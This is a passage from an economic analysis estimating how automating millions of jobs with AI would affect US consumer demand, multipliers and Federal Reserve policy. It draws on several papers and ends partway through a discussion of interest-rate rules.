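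After a stock market rise, employment and payroll grew faster in counties with more stock wealth, and the gains were in businesses that serve local customers and in home building. The researchers calculate that each extra dollar of stock wealth raises annual spending by 3.2 cents after about two years. A 20 percent rise in share prices would raise the national wage bill by at least 1.7 percent, unless the Fed or another policymaker countered it.

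Beach and colleagues used national data and found that households spend just over 1 cent of each extra dollar of stock wealth, compared with about 5 cents for housing. They also found that the highest-income fifth of households spends 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, while everyone else spends 7.5 cents. As wealth became more concentrated, spending per extra dollar of total wealth fell from 3.3 cents before 2012 to 2.7 cents afterward.

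Oxford Economics' *US Consumers still riding the “wealth effect” coattails* (2025), by contrast, reports that the effect has strengthened over the past 15 years. Ma (2025) reports an estimate of 5 cents of spending per dollar of stock wealth, up from less than 2 cents in 2010. Part of the disagreement may come from confusing spending per dollar with total spending. Shareholders can spend less of each dollar they gain and still add more to total spending if their gains are much larger. But that doesn't explain the rise to 5 cents, which is a per-dollar figure.

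To apply these estimates to the example, we have to convert profits into stock wealth. If investors expect the extra $158 billion of after-tax profit to continue and pay 20 times yearly profit for shares, stock values rise by about $3.2 trillion.

| Estimate | Spending per dollar of stock wealth | Extra spending per year |
|---|---|---|
| Beach and colleagues | 1 cent | $32 billion |
| Bivens | 2 cents | $64 billion |
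| Chodorow-Reich and colleagues | 3.2 cents | $102 billion |
| Ma | 5 cents | $160 billion |

The last row is hard to believe because it implies that shareholders would spend all of the extra profit, and most of them are wealthy people who save a lot. They could also spend more well before the layoffs, since share prices would rise early if investors foresaw the profits years ahead. They may then have little reason to increase their spending again when the layoffs happen. Shareholders' extra spending already includes what they buy with their dividends, so adding a separate amount for dividends would count that spending twice.

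### How much of 2025's consumption growth came from wealth

*Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?* (Bigot and Espic, 2026), a post from France's central bank, estimates that rising household wealth accounted for about half of the 2.1 percent growth in US consumption in 2025. Stocks probably account for most of that effect, since the S&P 500 index rose by around 80 percent from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 and the economists found no significant short-term effect of house prices. News reports have attributed all of the effect to the stock market, but household wealth also includes homes.

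The estimate is based on how consumption responded to income, benefits, credit, unemployment and wealth between 1990 and 2019, with those responses applied to 2025. The result depends on shareholders reacting as they did before the pandemic. Half of 2.1 percent of consumption is about $220 billion. If shareholders spend 2.7 cents of each dollar they gain in wealth, it takes roughly $8 trillion of gains to produce that much consumption. If they spend 1 cent, it takes $22 trillion.

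INSEE estimates that wealth effects added 0.1 percentage points to US growth in 2025, far less than the 0.7 points or so that Bigot and Espic's figure implies. INSEE was discussing AI's effects, so it may have counted only the part of the stock market's rise that it linked to AI. Even so, the estimates are too far apart to treat "half" as settled.

The support can disappear in either case. If AI profits disappoint investors after employers have cut jobs, shareholders and displaced workers would reduce their spending at the same time.

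### The 1.6-cent estimate

Bayraktar calculates that a dollar of gains from AI adds only about 1.6 cents to consumption. The calculation combines the Fed's ownership figures with Beach and colleagues' estimates:

0.874 × 0.8 cents + 0.126 × 7.5 cents ≈ 1.6 cents

Beach and colleagues measured spending of 1.6 cents per dollar of wealth, and reading this as 1.6 cents per dollar of AI profit makes owners' spending look negligible. Bayraktar applies the figure to "capitalized" AI income, meaning its value as an asset. If a dollar of lasting yearly profit raises stock values by $20, owners spend about 33 cents more a year, close to the 35 cents Wossnig assumes.

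The formula also combines two different groups. The 87.4 percent is the share of stock owned by the top tenth by *wealth*, while the 0.8 cents is for the top fifth by *income*. More than half of the 1.6 cents comes from the small amount of stock that everyone else owns, so modest errors in that part would change the answer.

Bayraktar then compares owners' extra spending with workers' losses. He assumes that for each dollar of gains, exposed workers lose 2.5 cents of pay and other labor income rises by half a cent. He concludes that the gains offset about 86 percent of the loss, but the net effect on spending turns positive if the half cent rises to 0.86 cents. In the running example, workers lose about 12.5 cents of yearly pay for each dollar of added stock value, five times what he assumes.

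The 1.6 cents also leaves out new investment, lower prices, the pay of AI companies' workers and the taxes that governments collect. It is a reasonable low estimate of what shareholders consume per dollar of added wealth, but it doesn't measure how much of the employers' savings returns as demand.

### An economy with almost no wages

If AI could do nearly all work, wages might fall to 5 percent of income. Demand could still equal output, but owners and investors would have to buy almost everything. Suppose output is $100, workers receive $5 and spend it all, and owners spend 35 cents of each dollar on consumption. Consumption is then about $38, so without government or trade, investment has to be about $62 for demand to equal output. Private investment is now less than a fifth of US GDP.

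Imas considers a case where the money isn't invested. Labor's share falls from 60 to 5 percent, and prices fall by 30 percent, but people already have most of what they want and buy only slightly more. With the spending rates of 90 and 20 cents, output falls from 100 to about 52, although the machines could produce far more. When Imas adds investment, investment would have to exceed half of output to prevent a fall. If interest rates can't drop far enough to raise investment that much, output shrinks to about 37.

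Imas thinks such a collapse is unlikely. Automation would probably take longer and leave some work for people, wealthy owners would find new things to want, and governments would act before output shrank that much. But he thinks weak demand could slow growth from AI.

Many growth models reach more optimistic results because they assume that all saving becomes investment. Wossnig's model, for example, assumes that the economy always produces as much as it can and counts whatever consumers don't buy as investment, so a shortage of demand is impossible. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) find that full automation of production would greatly raise growth, because machines could make more machines. Such an economy might mainly produce more data centers, power plants and robots, which investors could buy without wage income as long as they expected to profit.

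Edhan and Hellman ask whether such an economy could finance itself. They define "breakaway" as the point at which saving from machines' income pays for all further automation, without any saving by workers. Automation can bring that point closer even while it lowers output, because it moves income to owners who save more. But their condition covers only the supply of savings, so an investor can't use it to work out who the customers for the new machines will be.

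Some models even predict too little saving. Imas describes one by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young workers save part of their wages for retirement, and those savings pay for the country's capital. When software lowers their wages, they save less. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 percent, then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting level as the capital stock shrinks by 65 percent.

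Demand could hold up with almost no wages if owners kept finding things worth building, or consumed far more than rich people do today. This is untested in any economy. Investment above 60 percent of output would be far above even China's rate, which has been a little over 40 percent in recent years.

### The first-round effect in the example

The remaining line is the $200 billion of profit. In the high case, share prices already reflected the gains, so shareholders spend only $10 billion more and firms hold the rest or repay debt. In the middle case, shareholders spend $35 billion more, a little over 1 cent per dollar of added stock value. In the low case, they spend $50 billion more, and firms also buy an extra $50 billion of American-made buildings, equipment and software.

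The middle case uses an MPC of 0.65 for the displaced workers. The table gives the first-year change in spending on US output, rounded to the nearest $5 billion.

| | High case | Middle case | Low case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers spend less | −$170 billion | −$125 billion | −$75 billion |
| $100 billion to AI suppliers | +$15 billion | +$30 billion | +$60 billion |
| $100 billion in lower prices | +$45 billion | +$60 billion | +$80 billion |
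| $200 billion to profits | +$10 billion | +$35 billion | +$100 billion |
| **First-round effect** | **−$100 billion** | **about zero** | **+$165 billion** |

The change in demand ranges from a fall of about 0.3 percent of GDP to a rise of about 0.5 percent. The low case, which started with the smallest fall in demand, now has a rise. The middle case is exactly zero only by a coincidence of round numbers, but losing 5 million jobs could plausibly have an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

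Government borrowing helps produce that result. In the middle case, taxes on pay fall by about $80 billion after counting new jobs, and benefits cost $31 billion. Taxes on the employers' and AI suppliers' profits, and on AI workers' pay, bring in about $56 billion. Governments borrow the remaining $55 billion, which keeps private spending higher than it would otherwise be.

The result also depends on how employers split the savings between lower prices and profit. If employers in the middle case don't cut prices and keep that $100 billion as profit too, lower prices would no longer offset $60 billion of the lost spending. Shareholders would spend about $17 billion more instead, and demand would fall by a little over $40 billion.

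If automation displaced 20 million workers, new jobs would be much harder to find, and the workers could cut their spending by $972 billion, including about $875 billion on US output. Multiplying the middle case's offsets by four gives $500 billion, so demand would fall by $375 billion, or more than 1 percent of GDP. With the high case's offsets scaled the same way, it would fall by almost $600 billion. Multiplying the final results for 5 million workers by four would understate both declines, giving zero in the middle case and $400 billion in the high case, because it ignores the added difficulty of finding work. To reach the low case, AI suppliers and other firms would have to add $360 billion of American-made investment in a single year.

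Demand can recover or weaken further over time, depending on whether the laid-off workers find new jobs. If all 5 million have jobs at lower pay by the second year, they spend about $60 billion less on US output than before the layoffs, while the employers still save $400 billion a year. With the middle offsets, demand is then about $65 billion higher than before the layoffs, and that extra demand is needed to buy what the workers produce in their new jobs. If none of them has found work and their benefits have run out, they spend almost $245 billion less, and the same offsets leave demand about $120 billion lower.

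## Adding the effect of lower sales on further layoffs

In the high case, automating 5 million jobs lowers spending on US output by $100 billion in the first year. The restaurants, shops and factories that lose those sales need fewer workers, and the people they lay off cut their own spending. The multiplier accounts for these later rounds of spending cuts.

### From one round to the multiplier

Suppose restaurants lose $100 of sales. Their workers, owners and suppliers together lose $100 of income. Taxes would have taken $30 of it, so they lose $70 after tax, and with an MPC of 0.6 they spend $42 less. If imports fall by 10 cents for each dollar of lost income, foreign producers lose $10 of that spending and US businesses lose the other $32. The people who would have earned that $32 then cut back in the same proportions, so US businesses lose another $10, then $3, and so on. Including the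 first $100, US businesses lose about $147 of sales.

A little algebra gives the same answer. Let Y be output, which equals income. Consumer spending is a + c(1 − t)Y, where c is the MPC and t is the tax rate. Imports are mY, where m is the import share of each dollar of income. Call investment, government purchases and exports F, and hold them fixed. Then:

Y = a + c(1 − t)Y + F − mY

Collecting the terms with Y on the left gives Y × (1 − c(1 − t) + m) = a + F. Each dollar added to or taken from a + F therefore changes output by:

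multiplier = 1 / (1 − c(1 − t) + m)

With c = 0.6, t = 0.3 and m = 0.1, the multiplier is 1/0.68, or about 1.5. Taxes and imports both make it smaller, as CORE Econ explains. The small economy at the start had neither, so its multiplier was 2.5 and a $5 cut in spending lowered output by $12.50.

The multiplier belongs on the net first-round effect:

| 5 million workers | High case | Middle case | Low case |
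|---|---|---|---|
| First-round effect | −$100 billion | about zero | +$165 billion |
| After the later rounds | −$147 billion | about zero | +$243 billion |

Applying the multiplier to the $400 billion of lost pay instead would give a fall of almost $590 billion, four times the high case. This would be a mistake because it leaves out taxes, benefits, new jobs and everything the employers save.

The high case is now a fall of about 0.4 percent of GDP. Output per employed American averages roughly $200,000 a year, so $147 billion corresponds to about 700,000 more lost jobs. The true number could be higher, because restaurants and shops produce less than that per worker, or lower, because many employers cut hours before staff.

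The low case works only if workers are available to produce the extra output, which is reasonable with 5 million people recently out of work. The extra output would take about 1.2 million workers, although some of those jobs may already be counted in the replacement share as jobs the displaced workers would find.

The first-round effect in the middle case is zero, so multiplying it to include later rounds still gives zero, but only if the spending cuts and the offsets happen at the same time. If half of the $125 billion in offsets came a year late, the first-round fall would be about $63 billion, and later rounds would increase the total to $92 billion.

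For 20 million workers, the first-round fall in spending was $375 billion with the middle offsets and almost $600 billion with the high case's. The multiplier raises these to about $550 billion and $875 billion, or 1.7 and 2.7 percent of GDP. At the same output per worker, that would mean losing another 2.8 million to 4.4 million jobs.

### Why the rounds normally shrink

Each round in this calculation is 32 percent as large as the one before. The rest goes to taxes, saving and imports. Even if people spent every dollar of their after-tax income, each round would still be only 60 percent of the last, and the multiplier would be 2.5. For the rounds to grow, people would have to cut their spending on US goods by more than a dollar for each dollar of income they lost. A few frightened households might do that for a while, but a whole country is unlikely to.

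The argument is weaker in assuming that investment stays fixed. A restaurant chain that is losing customers will probably cancel its new branches. If firms cut investment by 20 cents for each dollar of lost sales, each round is 52 percent as large as the last. If they cut it by more than 68 cents, the rounds grow until there is little investment left to cut.

| Assumption | Multiplier | High case, 5 million workers |
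|---|---|---|
| MPC of 0.4 | 1.2 | −$122 billion |
| MPC of 0.6 | 1.5 | −$147 billion |
| MPC of 0.6, and investment falls by 20 cents per dollar of lost sales | 2.1 | −$208 billion |
| MPC of 0.9 | 2.1 | −$213 billion |

The last row is too high for an average, since part of every lost sale is profit, and owners cut their spending by much less than 90 cents for each dollar of profit they lose. Automation also lowers the multiplier slightly because it shifts income from workers to owners. At Wossnig's rates of 85 cents for workers and 35 cents for owners, a drop in workers' share of income from 60 to 50 percent lowers the average MPC from 0.65 to 0.60 and the multiplier from 1.55 to 1.47.

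All of this treats the number of automated jobs as fixed. But firms choose how much to automate, and they might choose differently once they start losing customers.

### Whether falling sales would stop firms from automating

*The AI Layoff Trap*, by Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University, asks why firms that can all see the loss of customers coming would go ahead anyway. In their model, N identical firms sell to the same customers, including each other's workers. When one firm automates a task, the industry loses sales of:

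ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Here w is the worker's wage, η is the income replacement share and λ is the fraction of income that workers spend on the industry's products. The firm that automates saves s = w − c, where c is now the cost of AI per task, not the MPC. Of the lost sales, it bears only ℓ/N, and its rivals bear the rest.

Suppose an industry has seven firms, and one of them replaces an $80,000 worker with AI that does the same work for $24,000, saving $56,000. The worker replaces 30 percent of the lost wage, so their income falls by $56,000. They spend half of any income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $28,000 in sales. Split evenly, that is $4,000 per firm, which leaves the employer $52,000 ahead.

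The cost of fitting AI into its work eventually stops the firm from automating more. The easiest task costs nothing to integrate, and the cost rises steadily to $80,000 for the hardest. (In the model's notation, w = 1 and k = 1, where k sets how fast this cost rises.) The firm stops at 65 percent of its tasks, when the next one would cost $52,000 to integrate. If the seven firms maximized their joint profit, they would count the full $28,000 of lost sales and stop at 35 percent.

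| Compared with no automation | All firms automate 35% | All firms automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Profit per original job | +$4,900 | +$1,300 |
| Workers' income | −25% | −46% |

Owners still come out slightly ahead, but they forgo almost three quarters of what they could have gained. A firm that automated only 35 percent while its six rivals automated 65 percent would do worse than either column, losing $2,300 per job compared with no automation. It would suffer from its rivals' layoffs without saving as much on its own payroll.

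Lower sales neither slow nor speed up automation in this model. Rivals' layoffs reduce a firm's revenue by the same amount whatever the firm does, and the next automated task still saves as much as before. Each firm chooses only once how much to automate, so no second wave follows. Falk and Tsoukalas describe an "arms race" that could end in "zero demand", but automation among their seven firms stops at 65 percent.

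The trap is worst when AI is only a little cheaper than people. If AI cost $60,000 a job, automating a job would save $20,000 but eliminate $28,000 of sales, so the firms as a group would do best to automate nothing. Each firm would still gain $16,000 from automating its easiest task, and would automate 20 percent of its tasks. Without integration costs, the firms would automate everything and each end up $8,000 per job worse off, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If AI cost $24,000 a job and there were no integration costs, full automation would be best for the group as well as for each firm, so there would be no trap.

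### What the model implies about taxes and basic income

Falk and Tsoukalas test several policies by asking whether each one closes the gap between what firms do and what would maximize their joint profit. Applying their formulas to the seven firms gives these results:

| Policy | Firms automate | Best joint rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Universal basic income | 65% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
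| Workers receive all of the profits | 61% | 35% |
| Retraining raises the replacement share to 60% | 67% | 50% |
| Tax of $24,000 per automated job | 35% | 35% |

A basic income goes to everyone, whether or not a particular firm automates, so it raises the firm's sales without changing what it gains from replacing one more worker. A profit tax takes the same fraction of profit at every level of automation, so the most profitable level stays the same. If workers own shares, some of the profit returns as sales, but half of what the workers receive goes to other industries. Firms wouldn't hand out shares voluntarily, since a firm that gives its workers a dollar gets back about 7 cents in sales.

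Retraining works differently because it reduces the damage each layoff does. If displaced workers recovered all their income, the gap would close, and if they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. Unemployment benefits work like retraining because only people who have lost jobs receive them.

An agreement among the firms would help if all seven kept it. Four of them acting together would cut their own automation to 50 percent, but each would gain by cheating, and rivals can't easily see how much work a company has automated.

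The $24,000 tax equals the combined loss of the six rivals, who lose $4,000 each. It is the only policy on the list that closes the gap, and the government could spend the revenue on retraining, which would reduce the tax needed later. Collecting it would be hard. The paper suggests using payroll records and audits, but most of the employment gap in exposed occupations so far comes from reduced hiring, and payroll records don't list people a company never hired. The paper also warns that a tax in one country could push automation abroad.

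In the model, a basic income raises every firm's sales, so the table is not evidence that it does nothing for demand. The basic income fails only to change how much firms automate, which is a separate problem from a shortfall in spending.

### Which results survive more realistic assumptions

The baseline assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products. Falk and Tsoukalas drop this assumption in an extension and find that the gap narrows but remains. If owners spend 35 cents of each dollar of profit, Wossnig's figure, the seven firms automate 63 percent of their tasks instead of 65 percent. Of the $56,000 saved on each job before integration costs, owners would spend $19,600, which replaces 70 percent of the $28,000 in lost sales. Owners' spending can therefore replace most of the lost sales while barely reducing the incentive to automate too much.

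Even that version leaves out the $24,000 paid for AI and the cost of integrating it, as if nobody received that money. In the running example, AI suppliers and their workers return between $15 billion and $60 billion of their $100 billion to US demand.

Wages are also fixed at first. If they instead fall as automation spreads, firms have less to gain from replacing people. If wages fell by a fifth, the seven firms would automate 46 percent of their tasks. Private and joint interests would still differ, and everyone who kept a job would have a fifth less to spend.

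Output is fixed too, and this assumption matters most for the question of further layoffs. The firms in the model always sell everything they make. When workers have less to spend, the price falls until all the goods are sold, so weak demand never causes unsold goods or layoffs. "Lost demand" here means lost revenue, because customers pay less for the same quantity of goods. The calculation in which workers and owners both lose is in dollars and doesn't count the benefit of lower prices. In this baseline, the falling prices that Albrecht counts on take effect instantly and protect output but not profits.

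In another extension of the model, AI produces more than the worker it replaces. The gap widens because each firm now also hopes to take customers from its rivals, but these gains cancel out when every firm automates. Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that better AI makes the distortion worse, but they acknowledge that customers also get more goods for their money and that their measure of welfare leaves this out.

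Free entry of new firms doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse, because each firm then bears a smaller share of the lost sales. The authors also argue, without a formal proof, that other forms of competition would leave the gap in place. They think modeling a single industry understates the danger, since layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others. The model does leave out workers' spending in other industries, but it also leaves out what owners and AI suppliers spend there.

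The model can be tested against profits. If the trap is real and large, profits should fall in competitive industries where many firms are laying people off at once, whereas ordinary cost-cutting should raise them. The national figures show no sign of the trap, since corporate profits took a much larger share of national income in late 2025 than in 1980. But the paper says displacement isn't yet large enough for the trap to show.

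### When the loop could feed on itself

A true spiral occurs only if lower sales lead firms to automate more, and *The AI Layoff Trap* does not include that effect. Suppose that each million automated jobs lowers sales enough that firms automate another 300,000. Those lead to 90,000 more, and so on, for a total of about 1.4 million. If each million leads to more than another million, the process continues until firms run out of jobs they can automate.

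Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, builds a model around this link. In simplified form:

change in the labor share = −direct automation − β × demand shortfall + new tasks for people

The coefficient β measures how strongly firms respond to weak sales by replacing more workers. The last term covers new work that AI creates, such as checking its output. If new tasks appear faster than AI takes over old ones, the labor share holds steady or rises. If automation is faster but AI's capability grows more slowly than a threshold rate, the labor share falls and then settles at a lower level. Above that threshold, the feedback between weak sales and layoffs drives the labor share toward zero. Faster creation of new tasks raises the threshold, and a higher β lowers it.

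Chen calls this a stress test, not a forecast. In 2,000 simulations with different assumptions, the median result was harmless because new tasks absorbed the displaced workers. About 14 percent of the simulations produced a demand shortfall of more than 30 percent. That figure would be the probability of such a shortfall only if Chen's ranges of assumptions matched what we know about the world.

The threshold itself is shaky. Leaving aside new tasks, Chen's formula is:

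threshold = 0.15 × (1 − β × MPC) / (β × MPC)

With Chen's values of 0.30 for β and 0.85 for workers' MPC, the formula puts the threshold at about 44 percent growth in AI capability a year. Yet the paper uses 40 percent growth as an example of the explosive case, and says workers' share of income collapses toward zero at only 20 percent if the government does nothing. The proof doesn't lead to the formula either. The paper claims in the proof that a strong response to automation makes the economy less stable, but the equation given there implies the opposite. The model also caps automation at roughly half of all tasks, which is hard to reconcile with workers' share of income falling to zero.

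The equation's most important assumption is that the demand shortfall is the gap between the sales firms expected and the sales they got. A firm that correctly predicts a bad year has no shortfall and no extra reason to automate. For the spiral to continue, firms would have to overestimate their sales year after year while laying off their own customers. Falk and Tsoukalas instead assume that every firm foresees exactly what will happen.

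Chen also assumes that owners spend only 15 cents of each dollar, which Chen says is below the usual estimates of 30 to 40 cents and strengthens the feedback. There is little evidence that the process has started. Across 22 broad occupation groups, wages grew more slowly where exposure to AI was higher, both between 2019 and 2023 and between 2015 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. The difference between the two periods is too small to distinguish from chance, and employment shows no clear relationship with exposure.

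In the high case of the running example, automating 5 million jobs lowers total sales by about 0.4 percent of GDP. For the loop to continue without shrinking, employers would have to respond to that fall by automating at least 5 million more jobs that they would otherwise have left to people. Some companies do use a bad year to make changes they had been putting off, but a bad year also leaves them with less money for new systems and makes workers cheaper. A self-limiting loop is much more plausible at this scale. If 20 million jobs were automated and sales fell by up to 2.7 percent of GDP, firms would feel more pressure, but each wave would have to lead to another 20 million automated jobs.

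### Workers who can't borrow until they recover

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion to Falk and Tsoukalas's, that firms automate too fast, but its argument doesn't depend on a shortage of customers. Displaced workers in the model lose income, wait for a chance to change occupations, perhaps spend time unemployed or retraining, and then earn more again, though less than they would have with fully transferable skills. Workers who could borrow against that later income would get through the bad years without cutting their spending deeply, but many can't borrow this way.

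The gains from automation arrive slowly, as workers move to jobs where they are more useful, while the losses come early, when displaced workers are short of money. A firm compares the two using the market interest rate, which reflects the patience of people with savings. To someone who can't pay this month's rent, a dollar now is worth far more than that rate implies. Slower automation gives displaced workers more income when they need it most, but it means somewhat less output later.

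This would happen even with a single employer, whereas the trap in Falk and Tsoukalas's model disappears if one firm owns the whole industry. It would also disappear if the government could lend or give displaced workers enough to get by, because then nobody would be short of cash when they needed it.

Beraja and Zorzi fit their model to US data, including the wages of different occupations since 1980. Without a policy, half of the eventual automation happens within 16 years. The best policy in the model is a tax on automation that starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. The tax extends the 16 years to 22. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of a 0.8 percent rise in consumption, while other workers lose the equivalent of 0.19 percent and later generations 0.08 percent. The overall gain is 0.2 percent. Wage supplements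 would have to average about $20,000 per displaced worker to help these workers as much as the tax does.

These numbers are modest, and they describe a slow process. Losing 5 million jobs in a single year would leave far more people short of cash at the same time. *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models the effect of speed more directly, with a retraining system that can take only so many people at once. In the model, when firms automate faster, the same number of workers eventually lose their jobs, but more of them are turned away from retraining, become discouraged and leave the labor force for good. If that is right, the replacement share in the example depends on how many years the 5 million layoffs take.

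Neither model gives a figure to add to the multiplier. Beraja and Zorzi measure how poorly the timing of automation suits the workers it displaces, and in their model all output is always sold.

### When losing one industry hurts the others

Closing restaurants and hotels during the pandemic reduced what the economy could produce. *Macroeconomic Implications of COVID-19* (Guerrieri, Lorenzoni and colleagues, 2022) showed that such a loss of supply can leave businesses that are still open without enough customers. The paper calls this a Keynesian supply shock. Economists usually expect a loss of supply to have the opposite effect, leaving buyers to compete for fewer goods.

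Their model has two industries, and one of them, say restaurants, shuts for a while. People who would have eaten out can buy something else now or save the money until restaurants reopen. If they are more willing to wait than to switch, the open industry loses sales too. In the simplest version of the model, where everyone shares income like one family, that comparison alone determines whether it does. In an economy with only one kind of product, or with products so similar that buyers don't care which they get, a shutdown can't cause this shortage of customers.

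Borrowing limits make it more likely that closing one industry will reduce employment in another. Suppose the closed industry employs 20 percent of workers, and half of them have no access to credit. A tenth of all consumers then have no income and stop spending. If everyone else is as willing to postpone spending as to switch to what the open industry sells, employment in the open industry falls by 10 percent, even though it can still produce as much as before. This assumes that wages don't fall and the central bank doesn't change interest rates.

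Automation is only partly like this. When a restaurant closes, it serves no meals, and nobody earns what customers would have paid for them. When an accounting firm automates its bookkeeping, clients still get their accounts, so they have no missing product to wait for, and the money that used to pay the bookkeepers goes to someone else. In both cases, though, workers who lose their pay and have no savings or credit hurt other businesses when they stop spending.

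Guerrieri and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a multiplier of 1.5 would apply to increases in spending as well as decreases. In their baseline case, a dollar of extra government spending raises output by exactly one dollar. The people with the highest MPC are the ones whose industry has closed, so the new spending can't restore their pay. It goes instead to people who spend a smaller share of what they receive. Displaced bookkeepers would be in a similar position. More demand for accounting would mean more work for the software, and the bookkeepers would benefit only if they could move to jobs where employers still needed people.

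When sales fall, the multiplier could be larger than the formula implies, because some businesses may close instead of just selling less. A café below an automated office, for example, may lose too many customers to stay open. Its staff then lose their jobs, its suppliers lose a customer, and its remaining customers may save some of the money they used to spend there. Guerrieri and colleagues call this the business exit multiplier, and in their model it can shut down more of the economy than the original shock did. It would matter most in office districts and towns that depend on one kind of employer, where sales can fall a lot even if the national decline is small.

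Price changes help distinguish supply shocks from demand shocks. *Supply and Demand in Disaggregated Keynesian Economies* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2022) found that a loss of supply in some industries raises inflation while a loss of demand lowers it, although either can put people out of work. Automation cuts costs, so if it also left businesses short of customers, both effects would tend to lower inflation. If unemployment and inflation rose together, that would point to some other cause, such as expensive oil.

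## Allowing for the response of the central bank and government

The calculation so far puts the first-year effect of automating 5 million jobs between a $147 billion fall in output and a $243 billion rise. That range includes automatic stabilizers, the taxes and benefits that cushion income without any new law. It leaves out new decisions by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which can change interest rates; by Congress, which can change taxes and benefits; and by states, which may have to cut their budgets.

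### How lower interest rates raise demand

The Fed sets a target for the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans. When the Fed lowers it, other short-term rates soon follow, and long-term rates usually fall too if investors expect the cut to last. A family that borrows $400,000 for 30 years pays about $2,660 a month at 7 percent and $2,400 at 6 percent, so lower rates let more families buy homes and encourage builders to start more. Companies can borrow more cheaply for equipment. The dollar also tends to weaken, which helps exporters.

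Share prices usually rise as well. Ben Bernanke and Kenneth Kuttner found in 2005 that an unexpected quarter-point cut raised US share prices by about 1 percent. Households own about $40 trillion of stock, according to Bivens's *Too Many Thoughts on AI-Driven Spending and the U.S. Macroeconomy*. At 2 cents of spending per dollar of stock wealth, a surprise cut of a full percentage point would add about $32 billion a year to consumption.

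Displaced workers benefit from lower interest rates late and indirectly. A bookkeeper without a paycheck can't get a mortgage however low the rate, and many homeowners would gain nothing by refinancing because they still have 3 percent loans from 2020 and 2021. The bookkeeper gains when builders, exporters and the businesses around them start hiring.

That usually takes more than a year. A rough assumption is that each percentage point of cuts raises output by 0.25 percent in the first year and by 0.5 percent by the end of the second. Estimates vary widely, so these figures only indicate the scale. Offsetting the 0.4 percent fall in the high case would take two years with a cut of just under one point. If 20 million workers were displaced and output fell by as much as 2.7 percent, the cut would need to be more than five points.

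### Why the Fed might cut too little or too late

The Fed doesn't have room to cut rates by five points. Its target range in early December 2026 is 3.75 to 4 percent, and rates can't go far below zero because people can hold cash instead of lending at a loss. Several European central banks went slightly below zero in the 2010s, but the Fed never has. It cut its rate to near zero in December 2008 and kept it there for seven years. When it can't cut further, the Fed can still buy long-term bonds or promise to keep rates low, though the effects are less predictable.

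Long-term rates also depend on other borrowers. Yields on 2- to 10-year government bonds rose by about 0.35 percentage points in the weeks before the September 2026 meeting, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026). Traders attributed part of the rise to heavy borrowing by companies building AI data centers.

Inflation is the more immediate obstacle. The PCE price index rose 3.8 percent in the year to October, and 3.3 percent without food and energy (Bureau of Economic Analysis). The Fed aims for 2 percent. It raised rates by a quarter point in September (Warsh 2026, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*). It held them steady in October, but two of the 12 voters wanted another increase (Rainey 2026, *Fed Holds Rates Steady Despite Elevated Inflation*). Almost all officials at that meeting expected further increases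 if the economy developed as they anticipated (International Business Times 2026, *Fed Officials Consider Bigger December Rate Hike*).

A sudden loss of demand would therefore first give the Fed a reason to stop raising rates. Officials might also take a while to notice the loss, because the unemployment rate can stay low when employers automate by hiring fewer people.

AI is adding to inflation. Fed governor Lisa Cook said in September that data center construction was raising the cost of labor, energy and building work across the economy (Irwin, 2026, *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*). She expected productivity gains to slow inflation modestly within a few years, but not in time to offset the pressure later in 2026. She thought it could be a mistake to raise interest rates just because chips and computers had become more expensive.

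### Unemployment that rate cuts may not cure

In October 2025, then Fed chair Jerome Powell said that job creation was "pretty close to zero" and that many companies announcing layoffs or hiring pauses were citing AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. That day the Fed cut its rate to a range of 3.75 to 4 percent. A year later, after an increase, the rate was back in that range.

By then, officials had begun to ask whether rate cuts would help. In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, Cook (2026) warned that in a productivity boom, "a rise in unemployment may not indicate increased slack". Slack is workers and equipment that the economy could put to use if demand were higher. Without it, lower rates would mostly raise prices. Cook suggested that education and workforce policy might suit the problem better. Another Fed governor, Barr (2026), also saw limits to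 what the Fed could do. He said in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that the Fed can address a downturn in the business cycle but not a lasting drop in demand for many kinds of work, and that officials may struggle to tell the two apart as they happen.

Fed Chair Kevin Warsh described three AI scenarios in November 2026. In the best one, workers and owners share the gains and the country stays near full employment. The Korea Daily's *AI economic impact* (2026) describes another in which output grows faster than its long-run average, but automation moves faster than workers can retrain and unemployment rises. In the worst, AI profits disappoint, share prices fall, and companies and households cut spending. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) notes that Warsh called these illustrations, not forecasts.

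Rate cuts suit the last scenario best because it is an ordinary shortage of demand. Bivens calculates that if share prices fell from 40 times earnings to 30, households would lose $10 trillion of wealth and spend about $200 billion less. That drop in spending is larger than the fall in output in the high case.

In the retraining scenario, the problem is a mismatch between workers and jobs. Suppose 5 million bookkeepers and programmers are out of work and the unfilled jobs are for nurses and electricians. Lower interest rates lead employers to advertise for more electricians. If the programmers can't do that work, employers bid up the pay of existing electricians, and prices rise. A mismatch would leave many openings unfilled as unemployment rose, whereas a simple shortage of demand would reduce openings in most occupations. Either could explain the longer job searches that Kaymak found in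 exposed occupations.

The running example contains both problems. The high case's $147 billion fall in output corresponds to about 700,000 jobs. The 5 million automated jobs are a separate loss, because the economy can now produce its old output without those workers. If they all found new jobs and each produced the average $200,000 a year, output would rise by $1 trillion, or 3 percent of GDP, and someone would have to buy the extra output. Restoring GDP to its old level is therefore much easier than restoring employment.

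A formula that the Fed publishes as one of several benchmarks, the balanced-approach rule, shows how much the diagnosis matters:

policy rate = r* + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 2 × (u* − u)

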